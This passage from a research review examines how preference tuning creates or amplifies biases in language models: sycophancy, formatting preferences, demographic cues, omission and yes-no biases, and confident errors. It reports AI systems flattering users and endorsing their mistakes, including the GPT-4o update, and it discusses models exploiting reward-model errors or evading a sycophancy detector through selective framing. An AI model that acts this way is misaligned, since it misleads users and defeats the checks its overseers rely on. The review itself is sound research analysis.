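In the 60 percent example, one can set the reward of every correcting answer to 0 and of every agreeing answer to ln 1.5. Then $m_0$ is 1 and $m_1$ is $1.5^{\beta}$, which gives these shares of agreeing answers after tuning:

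| Share before tuning | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 2% | 3% | 13% | 54% |

At β = 1, a model that started with an even split ends up matching the raters. At β = 5, it agrees 88 percent of the time, even though four in ten raters preferred the correction. A model that rarely agreed before tuning is harder to move, because $p(1-p)$ is small. Shapira and colleagues point out that tuning has little to amplify if a model assigns high probability to the correct answer whatever the user believes. The last column shows that stronger tuning can still overcome a low starting share.

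The gap in average reward determines the direction of change only when tuning is gentle. As tuning gets stronger, the highest-scoring answers matter more. In the example with the fawning tenth, the gap is negative, and very gentle tuning slightly reduces agreement. But by β = 1, agreement has risen from 50 to 57 percent, because tuning has almost eliminated the fawning answers and made the mild ones more common. A few corrections with very high scores could have the opposite effect.

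### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe an extreme form of this amplification, which they call preference collapse, where the tuned model virtually ignores what a minority of raters prefer. Suppose 51 percent of raters prefer one answer and 49 percent another, and the reward model captures this split perfectly. If developers maximize reward without a KL penalty, the model will give the first answer every time. With the penalty, the effect depends on the penalty's strength. A model that starts from an even split will give the first answer 51 percent of the time at β = 1, 60 percent at β = 10 and 88 percent at β = 50, where a higher β means a weaker penalty.

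In this example, the tuned model misrepresents the people it learned from even though the reward model is accurate. This can happen even when nobody is biased and both answers are good.

The starting model also contributes to the distortion. At β = 1, the tuned model reproduces the raters' split only if it started with equal probabilities for the two answers. Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with Llama 2 7B and the smaller OPT 1.3B, and found that one answer in a pair was often vastly more probable than the other. The reward model's preferences between the same answers were much more moderate. They suspect that length is partly responsible. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one.

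Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, applied to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model. This reduced the mismatch between the tuned model and its reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT, on a measure where 0 is perfect agreement. Matching the split in raters' preferences makes sense for matters of taste, where the goal is to represent everyone. It would not be enough for sycophancy, since a model that endorsed 60 percent of its users' mistakes would match the raters in the example and still give bad advice.

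### How much raters favour agreement

This view assumes that the preference data is biased to begin with. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested for such a bias in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's human preference data. They described each pair of answers by 23 features and used a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature predicted the rater's choice when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. Raters also favoured truthful answers, so the data contained incentives both for and against sycophancy.

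But users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) checked whether raters favour agreement when the user is wrong. It examined human choices in Anthropic's data, votes from the Chatbot Arena site and Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The table compares the answers raters chose with the ones they rejected.

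| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider this preference weak and found it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. On valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer won by about 14 percentage points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. On mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, it won by 23 points in Chatbot Arena and 3 in Anthropic's data, but lost by 2 in Community Alignment. They conclude that the data don't support the simple story that raters just like agreement and models learn to flatter.

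But a weak preference in the data can become a strong one in the model. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59 percent of the time in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, which is almost exactly the tilt in the worked example. In Community Alignment, they did so 52 percent of the time. Tuning on Anthropic's data would not necessarily produce a model that endorses 88 percent of mistakes, because the 59 percent combines valid and invalid claims, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these human choices. They warn that a model could learn a general link between agreement and reward from cases where the user was right, then apply it where the user is wrong.

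It is less clear why raters would favour a mistaken user. They may know the user is wrong but find agreement kinder, or they may share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared mistakes matter, this preference should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The large margin in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions, is consistent with this conjecture, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to test it properly.

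### Testing the prediction on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory mainly on factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others, the user challenged the model's first reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that sided with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with three open reward models trained on human comparisons.

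The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, and the corrective answers did on the rest. These proportions were similar for all three reward models, although the largest had about 17 times as many parameters as the smallest. The theory therefore predicts that optimization will increase sycophancy on some questions and reduce it on others.

To check this, the researchers used best-of-N sampling, in which a language model generates N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Increasing N strengthens the optimization without changing the language model. As N grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive reward gap and less often on prompts with a negative one.

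This result follows partly from the test's design, because Shapira and colleagues used the same reward model to measure the gap and to pick the winning answers. It is still informative, because the answers used to measure the gap came from a different language model than those in the best-of-N test. They also compared a public instruction-tuned model with a descendant tuned by PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. The descendant was more sycophantic, which also fits the theory, but this is a single pair of models. They report the descendant's rate only for all prompts together, so we can't tell whether the increase came from the prompts with a positive gap.

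The figure of 30 to 40 percent depends on how the researchers obtained the answers. They instructed the language model to support whatever the user believed to get agreement, and to put accuracy first to get corrections. Answers written under these instructions may also differ in warmth, length or confidence, so a reward model might be responding to an encouraging tone rather than to agreement. The researchers acknowledge this and did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some of the prompts also contain no mistake to correct, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

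The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization. A real reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons and can badly misjudge unusual answers, and strong optimization tends to exploit those errors. The tuned model might then become more sycophantic than the raters' bias implies, or develop some other fault that has little to do with the raters. The formulas predict the direction of tuning's effect more reliably than its size.

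### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

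OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer account. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses, which probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In the theory's terms, OpenAI had given more weight to a signal with a positive gap and less to one with a negative gap.

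The same preference for agreement may have affected the tests before release. If people enjoy agreement, a sycophantic model will look like an improvement in a trial that measures what they enjoy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users.

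This is the clearest case of the mechanism in a widely used product, but it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and published no comparison that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal. The memory change may have contributed even without a change in the rewards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question, and their rate of inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose by 21 points in GPT-4o Mini and by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus.

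### Lists, bold text and emojis

Formatting is much easier to study than sycophancy, because a program can count bold words, while someone measuring sycophancy has to decide what the user believes and whether it is true. Formatting is also part of the answer's text, so a reward model can learn a preference for it directly. The answer's position on the screen can sway raters too, but it is not part of the text.

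Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared chosen and rejected answers in several datasets. Among about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, 39 percent of the chosen answers contained a list, against 32 percent of the rejected ones. For bold text, the figures were 7.6 and 4.5 percent. GPT-4 seemed to favour bold text much more than people did. In data from AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, 43 percent of the chosen answers used bold text, against 17 percent of the rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-4 favoured emojis and links, a preference they did not see in people.

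The human figures are suggestive but not conclusive, because the answers people chose were also longer, at 192 words on average against 160, and a longer answer has more room for a list. For AI judges, the researchers could rule this out by asking the judge to compare an answer with a copy that had its formatting removed. GPT-4 Turbo preferred bold text 90 percent of the time, emojis 87 percent and lists 76 percent. The researchers did not run this test with human raters.

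They then measured how little biased data it takes to bias a reward model. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and removed the examples that contained the formatting being tested. They then added pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, with the formatted one marked as better. A reward model trained without the extra pairs preferred the version with a list 51.0 percent of the time. When the extra pairs made up 0.7 percent of the data, this rose to 77.5 percent. For bold text, the same share raised the preference from 57.5 to 88.0 percent. Even 0.14 percent raised the preference for lists to 71.5 percent.

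Such small amounts of biased data probably work because nothing else in the data contradicts them. When two answers are identical apart from a list, only the list can explain the label, and the researchers had removed the examples that might have taught the model otherwise. Human raters' preference for lists would be a much noisier signal, because the answers they compare also differ in content. The experiment therefore shows how readily a reward model picks up a consistent signal supplied by researchers.

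Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the bias carried over to tuned models, using four reward models to tune a chat version of Llama 3 8B with DPO. All four made the model use more bold text and lists, including the one trained without any of the extra pairs. In a second experiment, they compared ordinary DPO with PPO and a repeated version of DPO, which both keep generating and scoring new answers during training. These two methods increased the formatting more. One round of repeated DPO on 20,000 pairs had about as much effect as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and later rounds increased the effect further. The researchers attribute this to a model being able to add a list more easily than it can improve its content.

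Their settings also suggest how large β can be in practice. They used a KL coefficient of 0.1 for DPO and an initial coefficient of 0.01 for PPO, which correspond to β = 10 and β = 100 in the formulas above. Training usually stops well short of the ideal solution, but at these settings the KL penalty alone would do little to limit the effect of even a small reward gap.

### Demographic cues and opinions

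Social biases may pass through the reward model in the same way. Kumar, He and colleagues tested whether a reward model's preference changes when an otherwise identical answer begins with "I am a woman" or "I am a man" (*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, 2025). One of their main datasets came from Reddit's legal advice forum. Its labels show which of two comments received more upvotes, so the raters were ordinary readers of the forum.

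A reward model built on Llama 2 7B scored an answer higher with the prefix "I am a woman" than without a prefix in 98.8 percent of cases, and higher than with "I am a man" in about 90 percent. The prefix could also outweigh the answer's content. When Kumar and colleagues added it only to the worse of two answers, the reward model's accuracy fell 18 percentage points from a baseline of 79 percent.

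To trace where the preference came from, they also asked the underlying language models which answer was better before training any reward models. The models' preferences differed. For example, Flan-T5 strongly preferred "I am white" to "I am hispanic", while Falcon did the opposite. After training on Reddit votes, the models converged, favouring "woman" among the gender prefixes and "black" among the racial ones. This suggests that the preference data was the main source. By contrast, in the "love" and "freedom" experiments, Gemma and Llama reward models still differed after training on identical data. Both results make sense if preference data overrides what a model learned in pretraining only on matters that the data addresses.

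It is less clear what the models learned from Reddit's voters. Readers may simply value comments from people who speak from personal experience, and an opening such as "I am a woman" could suggest such experience. On Anthropic's data, in which machines wrote the answers, the reward models generally preferred no prefix to either gender prefix, and "white" to "black". Kumar and colleagues treat the prefixes as a diagnostic tool, not as something that answers normally contain. They did not use these reward models to tune a language model, so it is unknown how much of the bias would reach users.

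Reward models also seem to favour some people's opinions over others'. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models questions from American opinion surveys, converted their scores for the possible answers into percentages and compared these with the responses of 60 demographic groups. The closeness of the match with people in general depended mostly on the model. But the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The closest match was with people from the American South with less formal education. Adding a description of a particular group to the prompt barely changed the results.

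Elle did not compare these opinions with those of the people who labelled the training data, so the study can't show that raters were the source. The models could also agree for a statistical reason, since a reward model that scored every option about equally would look closest to whichever groups were most evenly divided. The seven models differed widely on stereotypes, which a bias shared by all raters can't easily explain.

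### Taking the bias out of the reward

If the problem is a reward gap, developers could try to close it. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that stops tuning from increasing agreement on a given prompt is

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the worked example, λ equals ln 1.5, the size of the gap. The share of agreeing answers then stays at its starting value of 50 or 2 percent, however strong the optimization. Among all policies that don't increase agreement, the resulting policy is the closest to ordinary RLHF, as measured by KL divergence. The penalty does not remove any sycophancy the model had before this stage.

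Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with a single λ, which prevents an increase on average. Both versions need a detector for answers that endorse the user's belief. Developers must also know whether that belief is false, or they would penalize the model for agreeing with users who are right.

Current detectors are good but imperfect. The AI grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used agreed with the majority of human judges on 92 percent of 299 answers. That may be accurate enough for measuring sycophancy, but training against a detector requires more accuracy, because the model gains reward whenever it supports a mistake without triggering the penalty. For example, it could frame the facts selectively without ever saying that the user is right. Shapira and colleagues recognize this danger and have not tried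 their penalty in training, though they cite earlier work that reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement score.

Correction can work well when a bias is easy to detect, as it is with formatting. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs, one for formatting and one for everything else, using counts of bold words and list items to separate them. They then dropped the formatting score. The preference for bold text fell from 89.0 to 50.5 percent and the preference for lists from 92.5 to 53.0 percent, with little loss of accuracy on a standard test. Deleting all the training pairs that contained bold text or lists removed the bias equally well, but it discarded 57 percent of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

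Kumar and colleagues reduced the effect of demographic prefixes by adding copies of the training examples with randomly assigned prefixes, so that a prefix no longer predicted which answer was better. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed. Training with racial prefixes also reduced the reward model's sensitivity to gender prefixes, but not as much as training with gender prefixes did. So developers may not need to anticipate every cue, but they do need to know roughly what kind of bias they are looking for.

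A more radical option is to rely less on human raters. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback based on explicit rules or on other models. But AI judges can also introduce biases, as GPT-4's preference for bold text suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The prompt did not mention sycophancy, yet the instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

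The researchers used an AI judge with these instructions to train copies of Llama 3.2 3B, and trained other copies with instructions that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the first set of models agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time and the second 36.9 percent. The difference grew throughout training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps, as one would expect if optimization enlarges a gap in the reward. It remained small even though the researchers had chosen values likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

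## The view that tuning creates biases found in neither the text nor the raters

Some tuned models make different errors from those people make. For example, they answer "no" to both a question and its opposite, or give a different opinion when a survey question contains a typo. A model that had only absorbed people's writing and judgments should err much as people do, so on this view tuning itself creates these biases, either as a side effect of what developers aim for or through a flaw in the reward or the optimization.

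A complete case for this view needs measurements showing that the base model lacks the bias, that raters lack it when they compare answers, and that the tuned model has it.

### "No" to a question and "no" to its opposite

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared four chat models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct) with 285 people from a representative American sample. The models and the people answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

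People tend to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, which psychologists call omission bias. The models showed this bias more strongly than people did. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the starkest figures, which come from questions about helping others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to do anything. The models did the same when it required action, but they chose it 99.25 percent of the time when it meant leaving things as they were, such as staying in a job you hate because it helps a lot of people.

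The models also tended to answer "no". For example, a model might say "no" when asked whether you should leave an important call to help a roommate with a serious problem, and "no" again when asked whether you should stay on the call. Cheung and colleagues repeated the test on 474 new participants with reworded dilemmas, and then on 491 people with everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. In the Reddit scenarios, switching between a question and its opposite shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

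The researchers looked for the source of the biases by testing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, Meta's chat version, and Centaur, which learned from people's choices in psychology experiments. Only the chat version showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Maier, interviewed for *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), blamed efforts to align the model with "what the company and its users considered good behavior for a chatbot".

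The comparison can show that biases arose after pretraining, but not at which stage. Meta's chat version had been through both instruction tuning and preference tuning, so the biases could have come from the example answers used in instruction tuning, before preference tuning began.

Centaur rules out the idea that any further training on questions and answers produces these biases. It is less useful for judging whether the base model had a hidden lean towards "no". Base Llama may have scored low because it answered haphazardly, as base GPT-3 did on the decoy questions. Centaur can answer such questions properly, but it learned from human choices, so its training could have removed an existing lean. The set of dilemmas was also small. *OMIT the Action* (2026), a later attempt to measure omission bias, lists among its limitations that it used only 13 paired scenarios and models from a few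 families.

### Taking the "no" apart

A model's yes-or-no answer to a moral question could reflect its verdict, a preference for the word "yes" or "no", or the order in which the prompt lists the two options. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these three factors using 20 dilemmas, ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and 1.35 million trials.

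Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and, in a separate prompt, whether it opposed it. Half of the prompts listed "yes" first and half "no" first. If a model's lean reverses with the order, it comes from position. If it doesn't, it could come from a bias toward the word "no" or a bias against affirming anything. To tell these apart, Huang replaced the words with the letters A and B and varied which letter meant yes. A model biased against affirming should avoid whichever letter means yes.

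When "yes" is printed first, a score of −1 means that a model always says "no", and +1 means that it always says "yes". Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91. Its preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and its preference for the option printed last accounted for −0.21. When letters replaced the words, it had almost no lean for or against affirming (+0.04). GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning scored only −0.08 with the words, but it leaned towards affirming by 0.42 in the letter test.

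So Sonnet 4.5's tendency to answer "no" is hard to explain as caution that raters or developers wanted, because a cautious model should avoid affirming just as much when it answers with a letter instead of a word. Luna's result also shows that tuning doesn't always push models towards "no". But Huang tested no base models, so a preference for the word could come from pretraining.

These biases depend heavily on the format of the answer. When the models stated their decisions in their own words and another model classified them, the classifications correlated well with the models' separate numerical ratings (median correlation 0.87). Someone who asks a chatbot for advice in ordinary conversation may therefore see much less of the yes–no bias than these scores suggest.

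### Less swayed by wording, more by typos

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared several base models with their chat versions on survey questions. It used 2,578 pairs of questions built from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, each pair with an original question and an altered one.

Some alterations are known to sway people:

- turning a neutral question into one that invites agreement ("Wouldn't you agree that…")
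- asking whether something should be "forbidden" instead of "not allowed"
- reversing the order of the answers
- adding "don't know" to a scale that already has a middle option
- removing the middle option

Three others, which earlier research had found to leave people's answers unchanged, introduced typos or scrambled the letters inside words.

The researchers drew 50 answers per question from each of nine models from 2023 or earlier, including three sizes of base Llama 2 and the matching chat versions, which Meta had tuned with RLHF. The chat models generally reacted less than the base models to the changes that sway people, except when the middle option was removed. But they reacted more to typos and scrambled letters. In the 29 settings where both versions of a model reacted significantly, the chat version reacted more in 23, and its reaction was 81 percent larger on average.

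People filling in written surveys tend to choose options near the top, so Tjuatja and colleagues tested models for this bias by reversing the order of the answers to 271 questions. The chat models' lower sensitivity was clearest when the wording changed, so the overall finding is weaker evidence about order. No model matched the human pattern on all five biases.

The chat models reacted more to typos than the base models did, but mostly less to changes in wording. This may be because tuning teaches a model to treat differently worded requests alike but provides little practice with misspelled ones. Tuning also makes answers less varied, which could magnify the effect of a typo. If a base model splits 55 to 45 between two answers and a typo reverses the split, each answer's share moves by 10 points. If tuning has sharpened the split to 90 to 10, the same reversal moves each share by 80 points.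 But this sharpening should make chat models more sensitive to wording as well, so it does not seem to explain the results by itself.

Every model in the experiment had some sensitivity to typos, including the base models, so it is more accurate to say that RLHF enlarged this sensitivity than that it created it. Tjuatja and colleagues found no clear effect of instruction tuning alone, which suggests that RLHF caused the increase, but their only instruction-tuned Llama 2 was trained on different data from Meta's chat models.

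### Drifting away from human behaviour

There is now much broader evidence that tuned models resemble people less than base models do. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. They measured how much probability language models gave to the choices people had made. In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the base model gave those choices more probability than its tuned versions did in almost every comparison.

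The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but they grew across generations of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The researchers also checked whether tuned models had merely become more deterministic. That alone would not change how often the models' most likely answer matched people's, but it matched less often after tuning.

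A tuned model can become less like people without becoming more biased. If it stopped making a common human mistake, for example, it would also become worse at predicting people. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reports signs of this in 120 pairs of base and tuned models. The base models were better at predicting people in repeated bargaining and negotiation, where players retaliate and return favours. The tuned models did better on one-shot textbook games and simple lotteries, where people are more likely to behave as theory recommends. Tuning seems to have moved the models towards the behaviour that theory recommends, even where people behave differently.

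In some cases the movement may go past the unbiased answer to the opposite bias. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven recent models on 30 business decisions covering six biases, drawn from the Malberg benchmark that Itzhak and colleagues used. Scores can range from +1, the largest possible shift in the human direction, to −1, the largest in the opposite direction. Anchoring was human-like, at +0.16, while framing (whether a choice is described in terms of gains or losses) scored −0.34. Loss aversion averaged −0.59, but results varied so much across its five questions that this reversal is uncertain.

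Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce any of these biases. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, was about as biased with several hundred reasoning tokens as with none.

Kraishan suggests that a reversal of this kind might result from heavy preference tuning. A model trained to sound rational could learn to maximize expected value, which on these questions would look like the reverse of loss aversion. This remains a conjecture, because the experiment included no base models. Still, the reversals went in the same direction in all seven models, from four developers, whereas Itzhak and colleagues had found that models with different pretraining could lean in opposite directions. The shared direction suggests a shared cause, which might be similar tuning or something in the few questions used to test each bias.

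The trend away from human-like answers is also not universal. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that larger or more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about economic preferences. But the study compared whole models, which differ in much more than tuning.

### A coin that favours the harmless task

Researchers can use released checkpoints to trace one unusual bias to a particular stage of training. Marks and colleagues devised the test in 2026, and Nguyen repeated it on open models in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026). The prompt is a message from a user who says that a coin flip decides which of two tasks the model should do, for example a harmless one for heads and a harmful one for tails. The message stops just before the user reveals the result, and the experimenter reads the probabilities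 the model gives to "heads" and "tails".

Since the coin is fair, both sides should be about equally likely. Marks and colleagues found that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them about equal probability, while the released version gave a higher probability to whichever side led to the harmless task.

A model might tend to choose "heads", or the task listed first, whatever the tasks are. Nguyen therefore presented each pair of tasks in four ways, varying the order of the tasks and which side of the coin stood for each, so that both tendencies cancel out in the average. Pairing each of ten harmless tasks with each of ten harmful ones gave 400 prompts. The bias score is the average probability of the harmless outcome minus that of the harmful one.

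Base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families scored close to zero, apart from a mild bias in the largest Qwen. Among the tuned versions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.08, Gemma 3 27B 0.58 and Qwen 2.5 14B 0.66. A score of 0.66 means that the model predicted the coin would favour the harmless task 83 percent of the time. The bias generally grew with model size, although the tuned Gemma 3 4B had a slight bias in the opposite direction.

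For OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, Nguyen could test every stage. The score stayed flat through instruction tuning and jumped at DPO. RLVR left it unchanged when the prompt was plain text and raised it further when the prompt used the model's chat format. OLMo 3 32B Think, a reasoning model that went through the same sequence of stages, never acquired the bias. Its DPO data paired the outputs of a strong and a weak model on reasoning tasks, whereas the Instruct model's data consisted of ranked chat responses. So the bias seems to depend on the content of the comparisons rather than on DPO as such.

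This is still not evidence about human raters. The Think pairs rely on a difference in ability between two models, so nobody needs to judge them individually. Nguyen does not report whether people or models ranked the Instruct pairs. An AI judge supplied most of the labels for the earlier OLMo 2, so the same may be true of the Instruct pairs.

Whoever ranked the pairs was ranking a chatbot's answers, not guesses about coins. Nguyen argues that the model's preference for harmless tasks had spread from its own answers to its predictions about users. One piece of evidence is that the tasks the model most disliked performing also tended to shift its guesses about the coin most, with a correlation of 0.62 across six models.

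Another comes from models that other researchers had trained further on bad advice given in response to ordinary requests. Two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, now predicted that the coin would favour the harmful task.

The tilt counts as a bias even though developers want models to prefer harmless tasks. That preference is reasonable when the model decides what to do, but here the model has to predict a coin flip, and a task's harmfulness doesn't affect how the coin lands.

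The distinction matters in practice because someone who used such a model to simulate users might underestimate how often users make harmful requests. The same tendency might do no damage in a chatbot that only writes its own side of the conversation.

The tilt also resembles human wishful thinking. But the base models hardly showed it, so the resemblance doesn't mean the model copied it from people.

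### Triple spaces and invented facts

Some reward model preferences are hard to attribute to anyone's aims. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for such preferences in Skywork-V2-8B, which then led a public ranking of reward models.

They gave a language model a set of answers with their reward scores and asked it to suggest features that might raise the score. Other language models then rewrote answers to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature counted as a bias if the reward model gave a higher score to the answer with it and an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the answer without it. The researchers kept the most promising features, asked for variations on them and repeated the process. Ten of the 17 candidates that reached the final test passed it.

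Extra space between words raised the reward model's score by 0.91 on average. This discovery began with a typo and followed two wrong suggestions, one that the model liked spelling mistakes and another about repeated words. Triple spaces raised the score by 0.41, although the judge preferred them only 3 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.41 means a 60 percent preference, the same as in the sycophancy example.

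Invented content had a larger effect. When users asked about events that never happened, answers with made-up details scored 2.52 points higher, equivalent to a 93 percent preference, but the judge preferred them 16 percent of the time.

The two cases probably have different origins. Raters are very unlikely to have rewarded triple spaces, because a web browser normally displays several spaces as one and raters working in a browser might never have seen them. The reward model more likely made an error about a kind of text its training data rarely contained. Invented details, however, could easily appeal to a rater who has no time to check them. The AI judge may have found them undesirable because it identified the event as fictional. Wang and colleagues did not show their pairs to human raters, so "undesirable" here mostly reflects Claude's judgment, although they removed candidates that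 they thought people would not mind.

A search that tries many candidates will also find strange preferences in almost any imperfect reward model. The experiment shows that these preferences exist, but not that tuned models learn them. A language model would have to produce triple spaces occasionally before tuning could reward it for them. Invented details are the greater danger because models already produce them.

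### Errors that grow more confident

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tracked another fault, confident errors, through successive stages of tuning. They asked models 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers in which the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 95 percent. The table shows the results for the version of Tülu 3 based on Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

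| Stage | Confident errors | Confident and wrong | Confident and right | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 0.28% | 6.49% | 4% |
| Instruction tuning | 258 | 1.16% | 13.25% | 8% |
| DPO | 621 | 2.79% | 21.29% | 12% |
| RLVR | 852 | 3.83% | 24.62% | 13% |

Tuning made the model more confident in general. Confident correct answers and confident errors both increased, but the errors increased faster, so high confidence became a worse guide to accuracy. DPO added 363 confident errors, more than any other single stage. Instruction tuning and RLVR, neither of which uses comparisons between answers, together added 426. More than half of the increase therefore cannot come from the preference labels, whoever produced them.

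Huang and colleagues attribute the part due to DPO to its loss function, which has the same logarithmic form as a reward model's loss. The loss is 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3 points and 0.007 when it leads by 5. It never reaches zero, so widening the lead always reduces it further. Disagreement among raters would limit the lead, but preference datasets often contain only one verdict per pair, and then nothing in the loss prevents the model from learning a narrow preference as a certainty.

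The researchers tested this by repeatedly training a Mistral 7B model on the same comparisons. It made 1,630 confident errors after one pass and 2,409 after eight. Putting a ceiling on the lead reduced the errors after eight passes by 35 percent, to 1,559, but changed the number after one pass by only 2 percent. Unlimited growth of the lead is therefore a convincing explanation for overtrained models, but it may explain little about a model that sees each comparison once. Qwen3 8B showed no runaway growth.

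The size of the increase is uncertain because two of the paper's tables give different counts. For the tuned Qwen3 8B, one lists 1,768 confident errors on these questions and the other lists 924. The direction is much more certain, since confident errors increased from base to tuned models in every family tested. The chat format doesn't fully explain the increase, because tuned models given bare questions without it still made between 4 and 14 times as many confident errors as the base models.

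### Matching the explanations to the biases

Developers' aims are the most plausible source of the coin-flip bias, which appeared in the pipeline that ranked chat responses but not in the one that ranked reasoning. They might also explain the omission bias. Companies don't want their chatbots to recommend something harmful, and they are rarely blamed for advice to leave things alone. A developer could test this by tuning two copies of a model, one with the safety examples and one without. Developers' aims explain the yes–no bias less well, because a model that answers "no" to both versions of a question isn't choosing the safer option.

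Errors in a reward model would probably be more haphazard. Reward models trained by different companies should make different mistakes. For example, some would overvalue triple spaces and others would not. Cheung and colleagues' four models came from three companies, and all leaned towards inaction and "no", which is more agreement than one would expect from independent errors. But companies may share data or copy each other's models, in which case their models could share errors too.

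Optimization could make a model too sure of its answers, as it apparently did with factual questions. But it could make a model say "no" in particular only if the model or the reward already had some bias toward that answer.

The remaining possibility is that raters have preferences nobody has measured. Cheung and colleagues showed that people don't favour "no" when they answer a dilemma themselves. Raters instead choose between two pieces of advice that a chatbot has given someone else. Someone who would leave the call in order to help a roommate might mark down a chatbot for telling a stranger to do it, because the advice seems presumptuous.

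Cheung and colleagues themselves partly blame human judgment, writing that the preferences of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI". That would mean the bias comes from what people approve of, even if not from how they behave. To test this, researchers could show raters pairs of equally long and equally well-argued answers, one recommending action and the other inaction, and ask which they prefer. Cheung and colleagues did not have their participants make this comparison.

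## How biased are raters when they compare two answers?

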